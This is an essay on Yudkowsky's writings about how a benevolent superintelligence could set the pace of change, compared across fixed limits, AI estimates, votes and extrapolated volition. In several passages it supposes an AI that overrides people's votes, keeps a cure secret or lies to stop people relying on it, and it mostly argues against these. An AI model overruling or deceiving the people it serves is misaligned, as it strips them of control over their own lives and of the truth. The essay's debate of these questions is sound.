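An AI that limits change to what it estimates people can absorb may make that estimate come true. People get better at coping with change partly by coping with it. If they never face more than ten reforms in a decade, they won't learn to manage fifteen, and the AI will keep finding, correctly, that ten is the limit. It could avoid this by letting people exceed its estimate when a mistake would be easy to repair.

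### Rules that work like gravity

Yudkowsky's own solution came from thinking about courts. At his Orthodox Jewish school, he had disliked the idea that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, and he assumed that the rule that judges should follow earlier decisions reflected the same reverence for the past. He later learned that the usual reason for the rule is that the law has to be predictable so that people can sign contracts and make plans. A judge doesn't have to find the best possible outcome in each case, as an engineer might, because the law exists partly so that people can look for good outcomes themselves.

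In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could help people by giving them a few stable, understandable background rules, much like those of his Nice Place to Live, and otherwise leaving them alone. People pray to gods for special treatment, but they deal with gravity by learning how it works and building wings. He doesn't claim that this is the best way to help, only that the best way would be at least this good, unless his proposal has some terrible flaw he hasn't noticed.

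Modern law fails his test badly, because no one can know all of it. In the comments he proposed a constitutional rule that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day, that would allow about 5.4 million words, or some fifty long novels. That limit is generous, and reading a rule is easier than knowing how to use it.

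Background rules could limit the speed of change without setting it. A new law might take effect one year after the vote. An adult who wanted her mind altered might have to ask twice, six months apart. People could plan around such rules and would still decide whether their society changed quickly or slowly. A rule that nothing may change faster than people can absorb would be different, because nobody could work out what it allowed and people would have to ask the AI every time.

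A commenter objected that rules good enough to help people might be too complicated for people to understand. A rule that prevented fatal accidents would have to distinguish human beings from other objects, which gravity doesn't, and accidents from dangerous sports. It might need so much judgement that something intelligent had to apply it. People would then be living under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. The commenter thought it might be better for the AI to seem like a person, since people have strong instincts for predicting other people and none for predicting such a mind.

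Yudkowsky answered that something mathematically complicated may be simple for people. A judge's reasoning is enormously complex, but other people can often guess her verdict because they think in a similar way. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are mathematically much simpler, but most people find them much harder to use. An AI that understood human minds could pick rules that people find easy, even if no human could follow how it picked them.

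This answer seems right for ordinary cases but less convincing for unusual ones. Another reader argued that a law can't be both unambiguous and clear to ordinary people, because removing ambiguity takes complicated language. A short rule will sometimes do harm. Making every law wait a year, for example, would delay a law that freed slaves. The AI could add an exception for emergencies, but adding many exceptions would rebuild the legal systems Yudkowsky complains about.

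Still, many people would accept some bad results in return for knowing what to expect. One reader compared the idea to unemployment benefit. He would much rather get a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide how much he deserved, or whether the money might encourage him to be idle. An AI that released each improvement when it thought a person was ready would be much like that official.

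The puzzle about the $250 also applies to rules. If the AI can forecast where every possible set of rules would lead, it could choose the set that produces exactly ten reforms a decade, and people would be no freer than if it had meddled every day. Yudkowsky's second view would allow the AI to choose using less detailed forecasts. It could then choose rules for what they let people do, rather than for the particular future they would bring about, though it might not be able to avoid knowing roughly what that future would be. One reader of the essay went further and asked for "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI dreams up" (FAI stands for "friendly AI"), which presumably means that people should be able to change the rules too.

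### Supporting characters

Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels about the Culture describe a society that has nearly everything a benevolent AI could provide. Nobody is poor. People live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can release pleasant drugs into their brains at will. Superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and centres of population. The one desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources is the wish not to feel useless, so it sends people to interfere, with good intentions, in less advanced civilisations.

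In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that the Culture's main problem is that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He considers this a bigger problem than their manipulation of people, which also happens in the novels. He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children fight the White Witch alongside Aslan, a godlike lion who could have led the armies and beaten her without them. He asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds around.

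One commenter replied that people do need the Minds, because human societies keep producing people who want to seize power, and only something stronger can reliably stop them. That may justify a guardian, but not one that also does all the interesting work. Yudkowsky would not have superintelligences take part in human life alongside people, and he wants the first one to have no feelings or experiences of its own if possible. Creating a new kind of conscious mind can't be undone, and he thinks programmers have no right to decide by themselves that humanity's role is over. An AI without a life of its own might be easier to treat as part of nature.

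He would let people grow more intelligent, at whatever rate was good for them, until they became something like Minds themselves. Only later would they decide what other beings to create. Even if the galaxy will eventually be full of Minds, waiting lets the people alive now keep the leading role until they have grown into the change.

One reader objected that, among six billion people, somebody's best rate of growth will be extremely fast, and she will become a superintelligent Mind long before her neighbours are ready for one. The AI could hold her back for their sake, though the reader thought it odd for morality to require this. If the AI doesn't hold her back, she may make her neighbours' efforts as unnecessary as a machine would have.

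None of this is a reason to delay medicine. Yudkowsky writes that people who need rescue should get it as fast as possible, and that the job is then done. Preventing suffering therefore can't give life a lasting purpose.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on CEV mentions two stories as warnings about AI that is safe but given the wrong goals. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots exist to protect people from harm. They begin by offering their services and end by forbidding anything risky, which leaves people little to do but sit still. As Yudkowsky describes them, the robots guard life and prevent distress but care nothing for liberty. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer discovers how to alter reality and remakes the world almost at once. People can have nearly anything they wish for, but the computer won't let them die.

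The stories suggest that who is in charge depends on whether people can change the arrangement, not on how fast things change. Some customers welcomed Williamson's robots, and Williams's computer grants wishes all day long, but in both stories people who have come to hate the arrangement can't alter it. Neither machine is fully benevolent, since each serves a narrow idea of what is good for people. Even a kinder machine could leave them just as stuck if it treated its own judgement of the right pace as final.

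### Four ways to set the speed

An AI's designers could fix a speed limit in advance, or let the AI keep estimating how much change people can take. They could also leave the speed to a vote, or to what humanity would want on reflection.

| | Who can change the speed | If people demand more than is good for them | Whether the dying have a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Nobody, once the AI is running | They don't get it | No |
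| The AI's running estimate | The AI | They don't get it | No, though the AI counts their deaths as a cost |
| Human vote | The voters | They get it | Yes, with one vote each while they live |
| Extrapolated wishes, then direct voting | Nobody directly at first, later the voters | The AI refuses if they would clearly regret it, and refuses less often as they mature | Yes, through what they would want, and later by voting |

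A fixed limit has the advantage of being predictable. But the designers would be choosing for people who might live for centuries, and a limit that suited the first ten years could be absurd after two hundred. Yudkowsky complains in the 2004 paper that people who propose a few great principles for an AI never ask what happens if they chose the wrong ones. He suggests imagining that the programmers are al-Qaeda terrorists who are careful, clever and sincerely anxious not to ruin the future. Nobody would advise them to build in their own favourite rules, so other programmers shouldn't build in theirs. By the same reasoning, nobody should build in a permanent speed limit.

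A limit could also be deadly if the designers forgot to exempt medicine. No one could repair the mistake, however many people asked.

The AI's running estimate would correct itself, and with good enough information it might come closest to the speed that does people the least harm. But people could influence it only by changing the evidence, which would give them a reason to act calm if they wanted faster change or miserable if they hated it. Yudkowsky foresaw a similar temptation in CEV. He wanted his own choices to count in the AI's picture of humanity, but not in any way he could understand well enough to manipulate for childish ends. A superintelligence would probably see through such acting, leaving people no way to influence the speed.

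If an AI sets the pace of change, it decides how much weight to give the interests of people who are dying, and they have no part in the decision. It may give those interests enormous weight and cure them immediately, in which case most of them would hardly mind having been left out.

A vote is the plainest way to put people in charge, but it also lets them make terrible choices, and they might vote to triple everyone's intelligence by the end of the month. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life a helper should give way once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks a superintelligence is in a different position. If a genie warns Fred that his wish will kill him and then grants it because Fred insists, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting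 Fred.

The case for letting an AI overrule people is persuasive when what they want would be fatal, but most decisions about speed are less dangerous. Voters who tried too many reforms at once could slow down at the next election, having learned something about themselves, and an AI that vetoed every such mistake would keep them from learning. It would make more sense for the AI to stop voters only when they couldn't recover from going too fast.

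If the pace of medicine were put to a vote, the dying would be a small minority whom everyone else could outvote. At today's death rate, people with less than a year to live are under 1 per cent of the population, and those with less than ten years are about 7.5 per cent. The majority might be generous, because the dying have families and anyone could turn out to be one of them. But a four-year-old with leukaemia has no vote, and people who die before an election can't vote in it. It would be safer to let each patient decide for herself than to put medicine to a vote.

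A vote for slow change can also mislead if the people who want fast change keep leaving, because even a large and steady majority may reflect only the views of those who stayed. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out that the Culture stays recognisably human partly because its dissenters can and do move on to a higher form of existence.

### When votes replace predictions

CEV would combine prediction with voting. The AI would give some weight to what people want now, but may override it if it predicts that their later selves would look back in horror. As people mature and their decisions come closer to what they would want on reflection, their votes would take over. Yudkowsky is pleased that this shift needs no extra mechanism, because the AI keeps working out what people would want on reflection, and more and more often that is what they have just voted for.

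Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that humanity never hands its future to an outside god. In the early years, though, people might find it hard to tell CEV from rule by such a god. Only the AI would know how far their decisions were from what they would want, so it would be the only judge of whether they had grown up. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of giving more weight to the wise and kind, because it seems to him like disenfranchisement. CEV does treat everyone alike, but it does so by letting a prediction of what people would want overrule what all of them actually decide.

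It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible. Yudkowsky admits that before direct voting begins, the AI may make some choices that no individual human intended. He is willing to assign responsibility for the rescue as a whole to his institute and its donors. A widow whose husband died while the AI held something back might find that unsatisfying, since she couldn't vote the institute or its donors out.

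People could check some of the AI's predictions without being influenced by them. The AI could record what it expected people to think of a decision in twenty years and keep the prediction sealed until then. If it had overruled a vote for fast change because it expected people to regret the change, they could see whether people elsewhere who had voted for fast change and got it did regret it. If the AI's predictions proved accurate, people would have a reason other than its persuasiveness to trust its next refusal.

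People could take a long time to learn to make good decisions together. Suppose they now come to regret 20 of every 100 decisions they make together, and that this number falls by 5 per cent a year. It would take about 45 years to fall to 2. Many people over 50 would die before then unless the AI had already dealt with ageing. An AI that wants people to take charge of their own future therefore has a special reason to keep them alive, because anyone who dies before then will never get to help decide it.

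The dying might do better under CEV than in an ordinary election, because CEV takes account of how strongly people feel. If each strong preference counted as much as about six weak ones, as Yudkowsky's illustrative figures imply, the 7.5 per cent of people with less than ten years to live could offset the weak preference of 45 per cent.

The paper also hints at a simpler arrangement. Until the programmers finally set the AI going, Yudkowsky would let them switch it off if they dislike what they see, but not steer it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Citizens could have a similar power to halt particular changes. Voters may have no idea how fast family law should develop, yet still know that they want to stop and think before the next reform. The power shouldn't extend to a neighbour's medical treatment, or to reforms that free people from those voters' control.

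### Keeping a cure secret

An AI that held back a cure would have to decide what to tell people about it. Being honest would make the delay much harder to keep up. If it announced that it could end all cancer but would wait ten years, that decision would dominate public debate.

*Free to Optimize* considers a related lie. To stop people from relying on it too much, an AI could pretend that it wouldn't help them in a crisis and then help anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he rejects the idea for a different reason. People want to actually steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do, just as they want a lover with real feelings and not a convincing puppet. An AI that respects what people want must therefore respect their wish not to be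 fooled.

Toby Ord asked in the comments whether Yudkowsky meant that someone could be in the same state of mind in two situations and still have more fun in one of them. Yudkowsky said yes. By "fun" he meant what is worth having in a life, which depends on facts outside a person's head. On this view, a secret delay wrongs people even if they never find out.

Someone who thinks only experiences matter could reject this and still have reasons to object to the secret. A patient who knew a cure existed might refuse surgery that would cripple her and try to hold on until it came. Scientists might spend their whole careers looking for a drug the AI had already designed. If the truth came out, every bereaved family would know the AI had watched and said nothing, and people would doubt whatever else it had told them.

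In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky prefers an AI that doesn't argue with people or show its reasoning, which seems to conflict with this. He thinks someone who argues against her own extrapolated wishes may talk herself out of a good answer she would otherwise have reached. He also says the AI's conclusions have no moral authority and nobody has to change her opinions to match them, since people need practice in making up their own minds. He thinks complete silence might be a suitable reply to someone who disagrees with what the AI does.

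The two positions are compatible if the AI is honest about its actions but keeps quiet about its reasons. It could say that it has a treatment and won't release it yet, without trying to persuade anyone that this is right. People would find this maddening, but they would know what the AI was withholding and could protest, vote or start work on their own version.

Silence about the cure itself is harder to defend. Suppose a mother asks whether anything could save her son. If the AI has a cure and says no, it is lying. If it refuses to answer only when a cure exists, she can infer from its refusal that one does. To keep the secret without lying, it would have to refuse all such questions, even when no cure exists. It would then withhold a great deal of harmless information to hide one fact that people badly want to know.

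Silence has some merit in other fields. Many mathematicians might not want to hear that the AI had already proved their theorem, and they could ask it not to tell them. But a patient hasn't made that request, and an AI that cared what she wanted could ask whether she would like to know.

### Keeping up with the changes

One can also argue that people need slowness to have any control, although the arguments so far treat it as something an AI does to them. People can't oversee changes they can't follow. Even if a very fast AI asked their permission at every step, they would be approving things they had no time to read.

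If a parliament can properly examine 50 major changes a year and an AI makes 200, there will be 1,500 unexamined changes after ten years. Even if the AI then stopped, clearing the backlog would take another 30 years, and by then people would have built their lives around most of those changes. An election would hardly help, because voters who choose a government every four years would be judging 800 changes with a single ballot.

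The AI could explain each change to the members, but they would depend on it to understand what it had done. Some results, like the suicides among young people in Greenland, also take many years to appear, however good the explanations are.

This is a serious argument against fast change in laws and customs. But a slow pace gives people time to take control without giving them the power to do so. If the AI alone decides to make 50 changes a year and chooses which ones, the parliament can study them all but still has no say in them.

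The argument is also weaker when the AI is reliably benevolent. People oversee a powerful system largely to catch it doing something wicked or stupid, which this one wouldn't do. They would still need to follow events to influence them and to tell the AI when it had misjudged what they cared about. How closely they would need to follow depends greatly on the kind of change. A patient can tell whether she feels better without reading the trial data, but a citizen can't easily tell whether a new constitution has made her freer.

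The AI could let people set the pace by keeping a list of reforms it was ready to explain and help with. A parliament would take the next reform when it had dealt with the last. If its members learned to handle 80 a year instead of 50, the country would change faster, and if they wanted a quiet year they could take none. The AI wouldn't need to estimate how much change people could absorb. But a lazy or frightened parliament could leave a good reform on the list for decades, so treatments for the sick shouldn't be on it and could go straight to the people who asked for them.
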